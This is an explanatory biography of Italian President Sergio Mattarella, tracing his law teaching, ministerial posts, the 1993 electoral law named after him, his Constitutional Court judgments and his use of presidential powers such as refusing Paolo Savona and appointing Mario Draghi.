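# Sergio Mattarella: from law teacher to President of the Italian Republic, and what his career gives to his statements on AI

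## Law teacher, deputy and minister, 1964–2008

Sergio Mattarella, born in Palermo on 23 July 1941, is the President of the Italian Republic. He took office in February 2015, won a second term in January 2022 and has now served longer than any previous president. Before becoming president, he taught law at the University of Palermo, sat in the Chamber of Deputies for 25 years, held office in six governments and was a judge of the Constitutional Court.

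Italy is a parliamentary republic. Its Parliament has two chambers, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, with equal powers. A bill becomes law only if both pass the same text, and a government stays in office only while it has the confidence of both. The prime minister leads the government. The President is the head of state, who represents the nation and guards the Constitution but does not govern. The members of both chambers and delegates from the regions elect the President for seven years. A Constitutional Court of 15 judges can strike down laws that conflict with the Constitution.

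### The study of Parliament

Mattarella graduated in law from La Sapienza in Rome in 1964, with top marks and honours. His thesis was on "La funzione di indirizzo politico", according to *La biografia del Presidente Sergio Mattarella*, published by the Quirinale, the President's office. *Indirizzo politico* is a term in Italian constitutional law for setting the state's aims and policies, and "political direction" is a fair translation. The Quirinale's Spanish biography, *Sergio Mattarella*, comes close with "La función de orientación política". Its official English version, *The President Sergio Mattarella*, uses "Public Policy Guidelines", which wrongly suggests administrative guidance. In Italy, the function Mattarella studied belongs to Parliament and the government, not to the President.

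Mattarella joined the Palermo bar in 1967 and taught at the university's law faculty until 1983. Profiles disagree about his subject. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Mattarella, Sergio* (2025) lists it as constitutional law, while the Quirinale lists parliamentary law, the study of the rules by which the chambers debate, amend, vote and oversee the government. Armao, who teaches at the same university, resolves most of the disagreement in *Il Presidente Mattarella* (2015), which lists Mattarella first as an assistant in constitutional law and then as a professor of parliamentary law. Parliamentary law is a branch of constitutional law, which helps explain why the profiles differ.

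Armao also places Mattarella in the "Palermo school" of public law. Its founder, Vittorio Emanuele Orlando, gave its opening lecture in 1889 and became prime minister in 1917, and many of its later members also went from teaching into public office. Armao is one of them, having served in Sicily's regional government, and he wrote in February 2015, the month Mattarella took office as President, so his tone is warm.

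Mattarella wrote about legislative procedure, parliamentary scrutiny of the government, and compensation for expropriated land. He also wrote about the government of Sicily, covering the region's role in the economy, the growth of its administration and its controls over local councils. His essay "Il bicameralismo", on the division of a parliament into two chambers, began as a talk to Italian and German public lawyers in Palermo in May 1981 and came out in a leading law journal in 1983. Morrone (2015) examines it in detail in *Il "presidente costituzionalista" e le riforme*.

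In the essay, Mattarella answered two complaints about Italy's two equal chambers. The first was that passing every bill twice made Parliament slow. He pointed to the large number of laws Parliament was passing, which Morrone remarks was true then but no longer is. The second was that the system produced laws for small interest groups. Mattarella agreed that such laws were a problem but denied that the second chamber caused them. He blamed the way committees worked, the weak limits on members' power to propose spending, and the large number of members. He also defended the groups themselves. Anyone who accepts pluralism, he wrote, can hardly be scandalised when groups knock at Parliament's door. He distinguished criticising lawmakers who sacrifice the general interest to a small group from shutting that group out of lawmaking.

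He then dismissed the proposed reforms, which ranged from abolishing the Senate to making it a chamber of the regions, as answers to "pseudo-problems". He argued, for example, that the regions already had a voice through the ties between local politicians and the national parties. He concluded that only a small part of the system's faults came from having two chambers. The real causes included "the absence of a guiding power of the Government over Parliament", the lack of any priority for government bills, and the voting systems.

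Morrone reads this ending as a programme for giving the government full and exclusive control of political direction. That goes further than the words he quotes, in which Mattarella identifies a weakness but leaves the remedy fairly open. Morrone was writing the day after Mattarella's inauguration, in support of the plan by the then prime minister, Matteo Renzi, to cut down the Senate, and a President who had once called for stronger government was useful to that case. Still, the quoted words show that in 1983 Mattarella thought Italian governments were too weak in Parliament, perhaps an unexpected view for a teacher of parliamentary law.

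### Minister, and a resignation

On 6 January 1980 the Sicilian Mafia murdered Mattarella's elder brother Piersanti, the president of the Sicilian region. According to The Local's *Profile*, the murder persuaded Mattarella to enter politics. In 1983 voters in western Sicily elected him to the Chamber of Deputies as a member of the left wing of Christian Democracy, the Catholic party that had led nearly every government since the Second World War.

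From July 1987 to July 1989 he was minister for relations with Parliament, responsible for the government's bills in the two chambers. Two reforms from those years concerned the weaknesses he had listed as a scholar. One was Law 400 of 1988 on the Prime Minister's Office, a law the Constitution had called for in 1948. It set out how the prime minister coordinates the ministers and how the cabinet takes decisions.

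The other reform made open voting the normal procedure and kept secret ballots only as an exception. Until 1988 the Chamber held its final votes on bills by secret ballot, so deputies of the majority could anonymously sink their own government's measures. Italians call such deputies *franchi tiratori*, or snipers. It is hard to say how much of this change was Mattarella's doing, because the chambers write their own rules of procedure and a minister can only negotiate over them.

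Mattarella moved to the Ministry of Education in July 1989 and stayed a year. In January 1990 he held a national conference on schools. Law 148 of 1990 then replaced the single teacher for each primary school class with a team of three teachers for every two classes.

His time there ended over television. Silvio Berlusconi, then a businessman, owned Italy's main private channels, and Parliament was debating the first general broadcasting law, known as the Mammì law after the minister who sponsored it. The dispute was over advertising, and the government put forward one large amendment covering articles 11, 16 and 17 of the bill. Di Micheli (1990), in *«Sugli spot ci rivedremo al Senato»*, used the nickname *salva-spot* ("ad-saver") for it. The prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, made the amendment a question of confidence, so deputies of the majority who disliked the text could no longer defeat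 it without bringing down the government.

Five ministers from the Christian Democratic left, including Mattarella, resigned because they held that the law served Berlusconi's interests. Andreotti replaced all five and went ahead with the vote rather than treat the resignations as a government crisis, as l'Unità's *Andreotti chiama i rincalzi* (1990) reported on 28 July. *L'Unità* was the Communist Party's newspaper and hostile to Andreotti, but its dates show that the ministers resigned over the confidence vote, several days before Parliament passed the law, and not in response to its passage, as some profiles say. The reshuffled government won the Chamber's confidence on Saturday 28 July, and the vote on the amendment was set for the Monday.

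The final vote on the whole bill came on 1 August. The Speaker, Nilde Iotti, planned to hold it in secret, since Mattarella's earlier reform of the rules still allowed secrecy where essential rights were at stake. L'Unità's *Legge tv, finale sul voto segreto* (1990) recounts that the Socialists, who were in the government, attacked her for it. A secret ballot would have let the dissenters oppose the bill without being identified. The bill still became law in August, and Mattarella's resignation as a minister over who would profit from commercial television did not change it.

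### The Mattarellum

The electoral law of 1993 carries his name. Since 1948 Italy had elected the Chamber by proportional representation, which gave many parties seats and made stable majorities hard to form. A referendum on 18 April 1993, which concerned only the Senate, struck out a clause requiring a candidate to get 65% of the vote to win a district outright. Without that clause, most senators would win their seats by simply coming first. The research service of the Camera dei deputati puts the turnout at 77% and the vote in favour at 82.7%. Parliament then had to bring the Chamber's electoral system into line with the Senate's.

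Mattarella was the bill's *relatore*, the deputy who prepares a committee's text and defends it in debate. He had earlier taken over the same role in a joint commission of the two chambers when the first *relatore* resigned. His drafts changed a great deal, as Pappalardo (1994) shows from the parliamentary record in *La nuova legge elettorale in Parlamento*. The first, in January 1993, gave 60% of seats to single-member districts, 30% to proportional representation, and 10% as a majority bonus, meaning extra seats for whoever came first. The commission rejected it. On 28 May he offered the Chamber's committee a text with no bonus and a 30% proportional share, to be counted in small constituencies. This would have hurt small parties, which calculated that they would need 12 to 15% of the vote in a constituency to win anything.

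Two weeks later, on 11 June, he gave way. He cut the proportional share to 25%, but moved the count to the national level with a 5% threshold, which the committee lowered to 4% at the same sitting. Pappalardo explains the retreat as a trade. The Christian Democrats cared most about having a single round of voting, while the Democratic Party of the Left (the former Communists) wanted two rounds, as in France, and was trying to win over the small parties with a generous proportional share. The Christian Democrats had also just done badly in local elections and could see that they might soon need proportional seats themselves. Pappalardo admits that the documents give only fragmentary support for this reconstruction, but the timing fits it well.

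The name "Mattarella's law" can mislead, because of the rules for the proportional share in his May text, only the deduction of winners' votes survived. He drafted a compromise, and Pappalardo, who is hard on nearly everyone involved, calls him a very efficient *relatore*. The Local repeats the news agency Ansa's remark that Mattarella was "almost mute" in Parliament, with only 29 public statements. That count can hardly include committee work, since Pappalardo repeatedly cites him from the sittings of May and June 1993 alone.

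For the Chamber, with its 630 seats, the final law worked like this:

1. Each voter got two ballot papers, one for a candidate in the local district and one for a party list.
2. In each of 475 single-member districts, the candidate with the most votes won. There was one round, and no one needed an absolute majority.
3. The other 155 seats went to party lists in proportion to their national vote. Lists with less than 4% got none of them.
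4. Before the proportional count, each list lost some votes for every district that a candidate linked to it had won. This is the deduction, in Italian *scorporo*. It equalled the runner-up's votes plus one, in other words what the winner had needed to win, and it could never be less than 25% of the valid votes in that district.
5. The votes that remained decided the 155 seats. Dividing their total by the number of seats gave the price of a seat. Each list got a seat for every full price it could pay, and the largest remainders took whatever seats were left.

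An invented country has 16 seats, 12 filled by districts and 4 by proportional representation. Each district has 100,000 voters, and each voter picks the same party on both ballot papers. In nine districts, party A beats party B by 48,000 votes to 32,000. In the other three, B beats A by 45,000 to 35,000. Party C gets 20,000 votes in every district and wins none of them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
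| List votes | 537,000 | 423,000 | 240,000 |
| Districts won | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Votes deducted | 288,009 | 105,003 | 0 |
| Votes left | 248,991 | 317,997 | 240,000 |
| Proportional seats | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All seats | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A loses 32,001 votes for each of its nine wins, and B loses 35,001 for each of its three. That leaves 806,988 votes for 4 seats, or 201,747 votes per seat. Each party has enough votes for one seat, and B takes the fourth because it has the largest remainder. Without the deduction, A would have had two proportional seats and B one. The deduction therefore moves a seat from the winner to the runner-up, though A still gets 10 of the 16 seats with just under 45% of the vote.

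Mattarella defended the deduction as a way to avoid an overwhelming majoritarian effect, and the example partly supports him. Pappalardo adds a more self-interested motive. The Christian Democrats were losing the north to a new party, the Northern League, and expected to lose many districts, so a rule that compensated the losers in those districts suited them.

The Senate's simpler version used one ballot paper, counted votes region by region, and deducted all of a winner's votes. Parliament passed both laws in August 1993.

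In the same month, Mattarella came under investigation after a Sicilian builder accused him. Corruption scandals were destroying the old parties at the time. Mattarella resigned his posts, and a court later acquitted him.

Italy used the system at the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2001. The first of these gave the centre-right a majority in the Chamber but not in the Senate, which is an awkward result where a government needs the confidence of both. Christian Democracy had dissolved by then, and Pappalardo suspected that the law's main author would have liked another try, this time with two rounds. In 2005 Parliament replaced the law with a proportional system and a majority bonus, parts of which the Constitutional Court struck down in 2014. Later legislation brought some single-member districts back, and the question is still live: on 16 July 2026 the Chamber voted by 217 to 152 for a bill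 that would abolish them again, as PD's *La destra approva una legge elettorale su misura* (2026) complained. (The PD is the Democratic Party, now in opposition, which Mattarella helped to found in 2007.)

### Deputy prime minister and minister of defence

After 1994 Mattarella helped bring what was left of the Catholic centre into an alliance with the left, against those in his party who preferred to ally with Berlusconi. He led his parliamentary group from 1996 until October 1998, when he became deputy prime minister under Massimo D'Alema, with responsibility for the secret services. He proposed to strengthen the prime minister's control over them and reduce the power of the interior and defence ministries. Parliament did not pass a reform while he was in office, but it based its 2007 reform on his plan.

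Mattarella was minister of defence from December 1999 to June 2001, and he oversaw Italian troops on peacekeeping missions in Kosovo, Bosnia and Macedonia. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999, when he was deputy prime minister and Carlo Scognamiglio was minister of defence. As a member of the government, Mattarella shared responsibility for Italy's part in the bombing. Some accounts wrongly date his support for it to his time as defence minister.

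Two laws passed in 2000 reorganised Italy's armed forces. One separated the Carabinieri, a military police force, from the army and made it an armed force in its own right. The other gradually replaced conscription with a professional army, and compulsory call-up ended only in 2005, under a government of the opposing coalition.

Mattarella did not serve as a minister again. His later parliamentary posts included chair of the Committee for Legislation, a small body of the Chamber that checks whether bills are clear and properly drafted. He did not stand in the 2008 election.

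## Judge of the Constitutional Court, 2011–2015

Mattarella spent about a year out of public office. In May 2009 Parliament elected him to the governing council of the administrative courts, which hear disputes between citizens and public authorities, and he became its deputy chairman.

On 5 October 2011 Parliament elected Mattarella to the Constitutional Court with 572 votes. Deputies and senators vote together for these posts, and a candidate needs two thirds of all members in the first three ballots and three fifths from the fourth. Parliament then had about 950 members, so he needed about 634 votes in the first three ballots and about 571 after that. He therefore won on the fourth ballot at the earliest, and only just. Berlusconi was prime minister and his coalition still had a majority in both chambers, so at least some of his supporters must have voted for Mattarella, who had once resigned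 over Berlusconi's television channels.

Only senior judges, full professors of law and lawyers with 20 years' practice can join the Court. The Court president's welcome speech, *Discorso di benvenuto del Presidente Alfonso Quaranta al Prof. Sergio Mattarella* (Quaranta, 2011), describes Mattarella as an associate professor, one grade below full professor, so he presumably qualified through his membership of the Palermo bar. He took the oath on 11 October 2011 for a single nine-year term and served a little over three years of it.

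### How the Court decides

Parliament chooses five of the 15 judges, the President of the Republic chooses five, and the country's highest courts choose the other five. Of those last five, three come from the Court of Cassation, which hears final appeals in civil and criminal cases, one from the Council of State and one from the Court of Auditors. The Corte costituzionale's yearbook, *Annuario 2025* (2025), presents this mix of careers as a source of balance.

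Ordinary citizens cannot take a law to the Court directly. Most questions come from a judge who must apply a law in a trial but doubts that it is constitutional. The judge suspends the trial and refers the question to the Court. The government and the regions can challenge each other's laws directly. Panizza (2017), in *Aggiornamenti in tema di processo costituzionale*, counts 286 rulings in 2014, 171 on referrals from judges and 91 on direct challenges. Most of the others settled disputes between public bodies over their powers.

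The Court's president assigns each case to a rapporteur, who studies it and presents it to the other judges. They then deliberate in secret. The rapporteur votes first, then the other judges from the newest to the longest-serving, and finally the Court's president. No judge may abstain. The rapporteur normally drafts the judgment, and all the judges read and approve the text. Assistants also do much of the work. Lattanzi (2020), who sat on the Court with Mattarella, recalls going through the cases for each hearing at least twice with his assistants, and writes that assistants often help to draft the judgments.

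When the Court strikes down a law, the law loses its force and nobody can appeal. According to the Court's published guide, the judges can instead delete a few words, replace them, or add a rule that the Constitution requires, and leave the rest of the law in force.

The Court does not publish dissenting opinions, so outsiders cannot tell how Mattarella voted. In the Corte costituzionale's *Annuario 2023* (2023), a member of the Court explains that every ruling can be called unanimous because all the judges work through the text together, but that it would be naive to think they all agree with it. The rapporteur may also disagree with the ruling, since, as Panizza notes, a rapporteur who loses the vote usually still writes the judgment. The judgments Mattarella was responsible for drafting therefore show what the Court held, but not necessarily what he believed.

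### The electoral law case

The best-known ruling from his time on the Court concerned the electoral law of 2005, which had replaced the Mattarellum. For the Chamber, the law worked like this:

1. Each voter chose a party list, and could not choose among the candidates on it.
2. The 630 seats went to the lists in proportion to their votes, apart from lists that fell below certain thresholds.
3. If the leading list or coalition had won fewer than 340 seats, it received a majority bonus that brought it up to 340, or 54% of the Chamber.
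4. Each list's seats went to its candidates in the order that the party had set.

The leading coalition got the bonus however small its share of the vote or its lead. In the February 2013 election, the centre-left won 29.6% of the vote, less than half a percentage point more than the centre-right, and got the 340 seats. In the Senate, a separate bonus in most regions gave the leading coalition at least 55% of the region's seats.

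The challenge began when Aldo Bozzi, a lawyer, sued the government in Milan. He asked the court to declare that he had been unable to vote in 2006 and 2008 in the way the Constitution requires. He lost in 2011 and again on appeal in 2012, but in May 2013 the Court of Cassation referred his objections to the Constitutional Court.

The judges first had to decide whether they could hear the case. A referral must come from a genuine dispute with its own aim, and Bozzi's suit could look like merely a way to challenge the law. In the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 1/2014* (2014), the judges accepted the case for two reasons. The ordinary courts would still have to rule on Bozzi's right to vote after the constitutional question was settled. Refusing the case would also have left electoral laws in a "free zone" beyond constitutional review, although they determine who sits in Parliament.

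In 2008 and 2012, the Court had already warned Parliament about the bonus's missing threshold, but Parliament had done nothing. The Court gave those warnings in cases about proposed referendums, where it could not strike the law down.

The Court now applied a proportionality test, which requires a law to pursue a legitimate aim by suitable means, restrict competing rights as little as possible, and impose no burden out of proportion to the aim. The judges accepted that helping to form a stable majority was a legitimate aim. They objected that, without a threshold, the bonus could turn even a very small share of the vote into an absolute majority of seats. This allowed an "unlimited compression" of how far the Chamber represented the voters.

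The argument also depended on the kind of system Parliament had chosen. The Constitution does not prescribe an electoral system, and the Court repeated that choosing one is a highly political decision. But Parliament had chosen a proportional formula, which leads voters to expect their votes to carry roughly equal weight, and had then added a bonus that overturned that proportionality. The judges cited rulings of the German constitutional court in support of this point. They did not say what threshold would have been high enough.

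The Senate's bonus failed more clearly, because it did not even suit its purpose of producing stability. Different coalitions could win in different regions, so the regional bonuses might cancel each other out or give the Senate a different majority from the Chamber, making it harder to govern.

The Court also struck down the ban on choosing between candidates. It objected that the lists were long, that voters could hardly know the people on them, and that every member of Parliament was elected this way. It distinguished this from systems with short lists, fixed lists for only some of the seats, or single-member districts. The Mattarellum had relied mainly on single-member districts, so it would not have failed on this ground.

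The ruling left the 2005 law in force without its bonuses and did not bring back the Mattarellum. The result was a proportional system with the existing thresholds, in which voters could now also express a preference for a candidate. The Court has to leave a usable electoral law in place, because the President must always be able to dissolve Parliament and call an election. The Court held that Parliament should judge whether the remaining system was a good one. Parliament passed new rules before the next general election, in 2018, so Italians never elected a Parliament under this version.

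The ruling left the Parliament elected in 2013 in place. The Court treated past elections as closed and held that the two chambers could keep passing valid laws, since the state cannot be without a Parliament. In January 2015 the members of that Parliament took part in electing Mattarella President.

The Court heard the case on 3 December 2013, decided it the next day and filed the judgment on 13 January 2014, which is why it is number 1 of 2014. Some biographies wrongly date the decision to 4 December 2014. Mattarella was one of the 15 judges who took part, but Giuseppe Tesauro was the rapporteur and drafted the judgment. The ruling left Italy with the kind of proportional system that Mattarella had helped to end in 1993, and the text does not show whether he agreed with it.

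### The judgments he drafted

Biographies credit Mattarella with 39 judgments as rapporteur. That is plausible, since Panizza counted 187 full judgments by the Court in 2014, or about 12 for each of its 15 judges. At that rate, a judge would have drafted about 41 in the time Mattarella served. Mattarella also handled some of the shorter rulings known as orders.

One of the 39 was Judgment 39 of March 2014, listed under his name in a digest by Forum Costituzionale. It concerned a 2012 decree that gave the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, more control over the regions' finances. Several regions with special autonomy objected. The Constitutional Court accepted that the auditors could examine regional accounts and criticise regional budgets. But it struck down a rule that let an adverse finding block spending approved by a regional budget law, because the auditors could not deprive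 a regional legislature's laws of effect.

The most important judgment he is known to have drafted also concerned outside control of regional laws, this time in Sicily. He had studied the government of Sicily as a scholar, which may be why he got the case. Court presidents had long tended to give judges cases in their own fields, though Panizza finds this tendency weaker in these years.

Sicily's 1946 statute of autonomy, which is older than the Constitution, required the regional assembly to send each new law to a State Commissioner within three days of passing it. The Commissioner then had five days to challenge the law before it took effect. Other regions' laws were also reviewed in advance until a constitutional reform ended the practice in 2001. Since then, the government has been able to challenge their laws only after publication, within 60 days.

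The reform also covered the regions with special statutes, wherever it gave them more autonomy than they already had. In 2002 the Court applied this clause to all of these regions except Sicily and freed their laws from advance control. In 2003 it refused to do the same for Sicily, holding that the Sicilian procedure was too unusual to rank against the ordinary one. An ordinary law passed that year had also expressly preserved the procedure.

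In November 2013 the Commissioner challenged one article of a Sicilian finance bill. Mattarella was the rapporteur when the judges took up the case in March 2014 (Corte costituzionale, 2014). They asked whether the Commissioner should still have the power to make such challenges, and referred that question to themselves instead of ruling on the article. None of the government, the Commissioner or the region took part in the new proceedings, so the Court reconsidered its own precedent without hearing anyone defend it.

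Mattarella was both rapporteur and drafter of the resulting judgment, the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 255/2014*, decided on 3 November 2014. The Court reasoned that it could compare the two procedures because both served to check whether regional laws were constitutional. It had made the comparison in 2002 for the province of Bolzano, which had also had a procedure of its own. Control in advance protects a region's autonomy less than control afterwards, because it lets the state interfere before a law is in force. Sicily was therefore entitled to the same treatment as the other regions.

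The old Sicilian procedure had once been freer in some respects than the procedure elsewhere, which counted in its favour. The state could not send a law back to the assembly for a second vote, and the region's president could put a law into force 30 days after a challenge if the Court had not yet ruled. The Court mentioned both points in its judgment, but they mattered mainly in comparison with the rules before 2001.

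The Court struck sixteen words from the 2003 law. This ended the Commissioner's powers over Sicilian laws, as a later order of the Court confirmed. Sicilian laws now take effect without passing through the Commissioner's office, but the government can still challenge them afterwards. Chiara (2015), in *Il controllo successivo delle leggi regionali si estende anche alla Regione siciliana*, called this reversal of the 2003 precedent "forced, but happy".

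### Leaving the Court

Mattarella was elected President on 31 January 2015, less than three months after the Sicilian ruling. On 2 February the Court met to take note of his letter explaining that he could no longer serve as a judge. It gave him the title of emeritus judge, though Panizza points out that its rules seem to require four years in office. Panizza calls the direct move from the Court to the presidency wholly exceptional. Enrico De Nicola had gone the other way, as the first President of the Republic and later the first president of the Court.

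Parliament left Mattarella's seat on the Court empty until 16 December 2015, when it agreed on three new judges at once. Another seat that Parliament fills became vacant in November 2016. In April 2017 Mattarella, as President, called in the Speakers of both chambers and urged them to get it filled.

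## President since 2015: elections, powers and limits

### The elections of 2015 and 2022

The regions send 58 delegates to vote for the President alongside the two chambers, three from each region except Valle d'Aosta, which sends one. The ballot is secret. A candidate needs two thirds of all electors in the first three ballots, but only an absolute majority from the fourth ballot on.

In January 2015 there were 1,009 electors. A candidate needed two thirds of them (673) to win in the first three rounds, and an absolute majority (505) from the fourth. Renzi, then prime minister and leader of the Democratic Party, proposed Mattarella without Berlusconi's agreement. He had his party cast blank ballots in the first three rounds and vote for Mattarella in the fourth, on 31 January. Mattarella won with 665 votes, 160 more than he needed in that round but eight short of two thirds.

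At his swearing-in on 3 February, Mattarella used the common comparison of the President to a referee. He said the referee would be impartial and the players should help by playing fair. *La responsabilità presidenziale* (2020) opens with this passage and calls the image particularly effective. The comparison fits some of his powers less well than others, since he appoints the prime minister and a referee has no say in who leads a team.

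As his term neared its end, Mattarella ruled out a second one. The Constitution allows re-election, but in 2021 he publicly recalled that an earlier president, Antonio Segni, had wanted to forbid the re-election of sitting presidents. Voting began on 24 January 2022 without an agreed candidate, and neither the right nor the left had a majority of the electors. The prime minister, Mario Draghi, was the obvious successor, but he led a coalition of nearly every party, and moving him could have broken it up and brought an early election. On the fifth ballot the right tried the Speaker of the Senate, Elisabetta Casellati, who got only 382 votes.

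Meanwhile, many electors had been writing Mattarella's name on their ballots, largely without instructions from their leaders. He got 16 votes on the first ballot, 125 on the third and 336 on the sixth. On 29 January most party leaders gave up on finding someone else and asked him to stay, partly because that would also keep Draghi in government. He agreed, and on the eighth ballot he won 759 votes out of 1,009, this time well over two thirds. Only Sandro Pertini, in 1978, had won more. His second term began on 3 February 2022 and runs until February 2029.

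### The powers and their limits

In Consulta Online's *The Constitution of the Italian Republic*, an English translation, most of the rules on the President are in Articles 83 to 92. These are his main powers:

| Power | Article | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the prime minister and, on the prime minister's proposal, the other ministers | 92 | The new government must seek the confidence of both chambers within ten days |
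| Dissolve one or both chambers | 88 | He must first hear the Speakers, and he cannot do it in the last six months of his term unless they overlap with the last six months of Parliament's |
| Authorise government bills | 87 | Ministers decide what is in them, and Parliament can amend or reject them |
| Promulgate laws, or return them with reasons | 73, 74 | He normally has a month to sign; if the chambers pass a returned law again, he must sign it |
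| Send messages to Parliament | 87 | Parliament does not have to act on them |
| Name five constitutional judges | 135 | They serve nine years, and he cannot remove or reappoint them |

Under Article 89, no presidential act is valid unless a minister countersigns it and takes responsibility for it.

In practice, the countersignature works differently from one act to another. Ministers write the bills and decrees they bring to the President, and he checks them. When he returns a law or names a judge, the choice is his, and by convention the government countersigns without judging it. Appointing a prime minister and dissolving Parliament require some agreement between the President and the government. Under Law 400 of 1988, which dates from Mattarella's time as a minister, a new prime minister countersigns the decree appointing him or her.

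Countersignature also protects the President. Under Article 90 he is not responsible for his official acts, except for high treason or an attack on the Constitution. Parliament can impeach him for either in a joint session, by an absolute majority of its members. The Constitutional Court then tries him, with 16 extra judges drawn by lot from a list of citizens. He is liable like anyone else for crimes unconnected with his duties.

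Appointing judges to the Constitutional Court is the President's power with the longest-lasting effects. By November 2023 Mattarella had chosen all five of the judges the President appoints, who make up a third of the Court. He had once been a judge there himself.

### Signing laws and sending one back

Mattarella returned one law in his first seven-year term. Francesco Cossiga, president from 1985 to 1992, had returned more than 20.

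The bill, which Parliament passed in October 2017, was meant to stop banks and funds from financing companies that make anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Helping to finance cluster munitions was already a crime, punishable by three to twelve years in prison, but the bill set only administrative fines for senior managers of financial firms. Mattarella objected that it would exempt these managers from criminal punishment while others remained liable for the same conduct. He considered this contrary to the principle of equality and to the treaties banning these weapons, and he sent the bill back on 27 October.

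He supported the bill's purpose but objected to a drafting error that defeated that purpose. Nobody in Parliament had much reason to insist on the old text, so the rule obliging him to sign after a second vote never applied. But an election followed within months, and Parliament didn't pass a corrected law until December 2021.

Presidents usually return a law only when it is plainly unconstitutional, and leave doubtful cases to the Constitutional Court. Promulgation is therefore weak evidence of whether the President likes a law. This applies to both the AI law Mattarella signed in September 2025 and the electoral law he signed on 9 October 2026. The Chamber had given the electoral law final approval the day before, by 227 votes to 164, according to Sky TG24's *Mattarella ha promulgato la legge elettorale* (2026). The law creates a proportional system with a majority bonus, which is very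 different from the Mattarellum. If he had returned it, the same majority could have passed it again and obliged him to sign.

### The refusal of Paolo Savona

The election of 4 March 2018 left three blocs in Parliament, none with a majority. Mattarella asked the Speaker of the Senate to look for an agreement between the centre-right and the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party. He then asked the Speaker of the Chamber to look for one between Five Star and the Democratic Party. Pinelli (2018), in *Appunti sulla formazione del Governo Conte e sulla fine della riservatezza*, notes that presidents had not previously named the parties in such mandates, and suggests that Mattarella did so to make each step public and avoid suspicions of bias.

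Both attempts failed. On 7 May Mattarella proposed a "neutral" government to last until December at the latest, but Five Star and the League, formerly the Northern League, then reached an agreement. They proposed Giuseppe Conte, a law professor who had never sat in Parliament, as prime minister, and Mattarella accepted him.

The parties wanted the economy minister to be Paolo Savona, an economist who had written a "Plan B" for leaving the euro. The spread, the gap between what Italy and Germany pay to borrow, was widening. On 27 May Conte brought his list of ministers to the Quirinale. Mattarella accepted every name except Savona's, the parties refused to propose anyone else, and Conte gave up his mandate to form a government.

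Mattarella (2018), in *Dichiarazione del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella*, explained the refusal that evening without naming Savona. He argued that the Constitution required him to sign the appointments and take institutional responsibility for them, and that no president had ever accepted orders in that role. He said he had warned both parties that he would look closely at certain ministries, and they had not objected. For economy minister, he had asked for a senior politician from the majority who was not seen as favouring a line that could take Italy out of the euro. He said the choice of economy minister sends an immediate signal to markets, and that uncertainty about the euro was already raising the cost of the public debt and threatening people's savings, which he had a duty to protect. He added that Italians could debate leaving the euro, but should do so openly, and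 that the subject had not been prominent in the campaign.

Luigi Di Maio, the leader of Five Star, responded by calling for Mattarella's impeachment under Article 90. Giorgia Meloni, the leader of Brothers of Italy, a right-wing party outside the proposed coalition, also called for impeachment and spoke of high treason. Matteo Salvini, the League's leader, said in a statement that Italy was "not a colony" (VareseNews, 2018).

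Critics argued that under the constitution, political direction, the subject of Mattarella's 1964 thesis, belongs to Parliament and the government. Two parties with a majority had agreed on a minister, and the President had rejected him for his views on economic policy. Economia e Politica's *L'affidabilità finanziaria dello Stato ed i vincoli all'indirizzo politico governativo* treats the refusal as a sign of how much a state's need to keep its creditors' trust now limits what its government can decide.

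Mattarella's defenders relied first on the wording of Article 92. The prime minister proposes ministers and the President appoints them, so the decree needs both signatures and either can block a name. Past practice supports this reading. As VareseNews pointed out at the time, earlier presidents, including Pertini and Giorgio Napolitano, had also refused ministers. In 1994, Oscar Luigi Scalfaro refused to appoint Berlusconi's lawyer, Cesare Previti, as minister of justice.

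The precedents are clearer on whether a president can refuse a minister than on what grounds justify a refusal. Scalfaro objected to a conflict of interest, while Mattarella objected to a policy. Mattarella's argument about the markets is the weaker part of his case, because almost any disputed economic policy can raise borrowing costs. His argument about the euro is stronger, because membership rests on treaties that Parliament had ratified, the coalition had not asked voters for a mandate to leave, and he was willing to appoint another politician from the same majority to carry out its programme.

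The impeachment had little chance of succeeding, because refusing one minister is hard to describe as treason and Five Star held only a little over a third of the seats in Parliament. Di Maio dropped the idea two days later, saying the League would not join him. Pinelli calls the episode an extreme example of the clumsy use of political power.

Mattarella's next step also failed. On 28 May he asked Carlo Cottarelli, a former International Monetary Fund official, to form a government, but even the Democratic Party would not support it, and the spread kept rising. The coalition then returned with a new list that made Giovanni Tria economy minister and gave Savona European affairs, and Conte's government took office on 1 June. Mattarella had kept Savona out of the economy ministry, but the parties he had angered still governed. In October 2022 he appointed Meloni prime minister.

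### The choice of Mario Draghi

The next case began when a small party led by Renzi left Conte's second government, a coalition of Five Star and the centre-left. Conte resigned on 26 January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mattarella first sent the Speaker of the Chamber to find out whether the same parties could rebuild their majority, but they could not.

On the evening of 2 February Mattarella publicly set out two alternatives, a new government with full powers or an early election. He argued that an election would leave Italy with a caretaker government for months while it was vaccinating the population and preparing its plan for the European Union's recovery money. Italy had taken four months to get from the dissolution of parliament to a working government at the 2013 election, and five months at the 2018 election. He asked all the parties to support a government that did not belong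 to any political camp, and the next day he asked Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to form it.

Mattarella chose Draghi, who had never stood for election and whom no party had campaigned for as prime minister. But the choice needed the support of parliament, which could have rejected Draghi as it would have rejected Cottarelli. He won the confidence votes by 262 to 40 in the Senate and 535 to 56 in the Chamber, with Brothers of Italy the only large party against.

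Draghi lost his majority in July 2022. Five Star refused to take part in a confidence vote in the Senate, and Draghi offered his resignation. Mattarella rejected it and sent him back to Parliament to see whether he still had a majority. On 20 July Five Star, the League and Berlusconi's Forza Italia all withheld their support. The next day Mattarella dissolved both chambers, because he could not find another majority as he had in 2021 to avoid an election.

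### Moral suasion and Judgment 1 of 2013

Much of a president's work never gets as far as a formal refusal. Italians use the English phrase "moral suasion" for the influence, without legal force, that a president has through speeches, letters and private talks. The Constitution does not mention it, and its clearest legal basis is a ruling from Mattarella's time as a constitutional judge.

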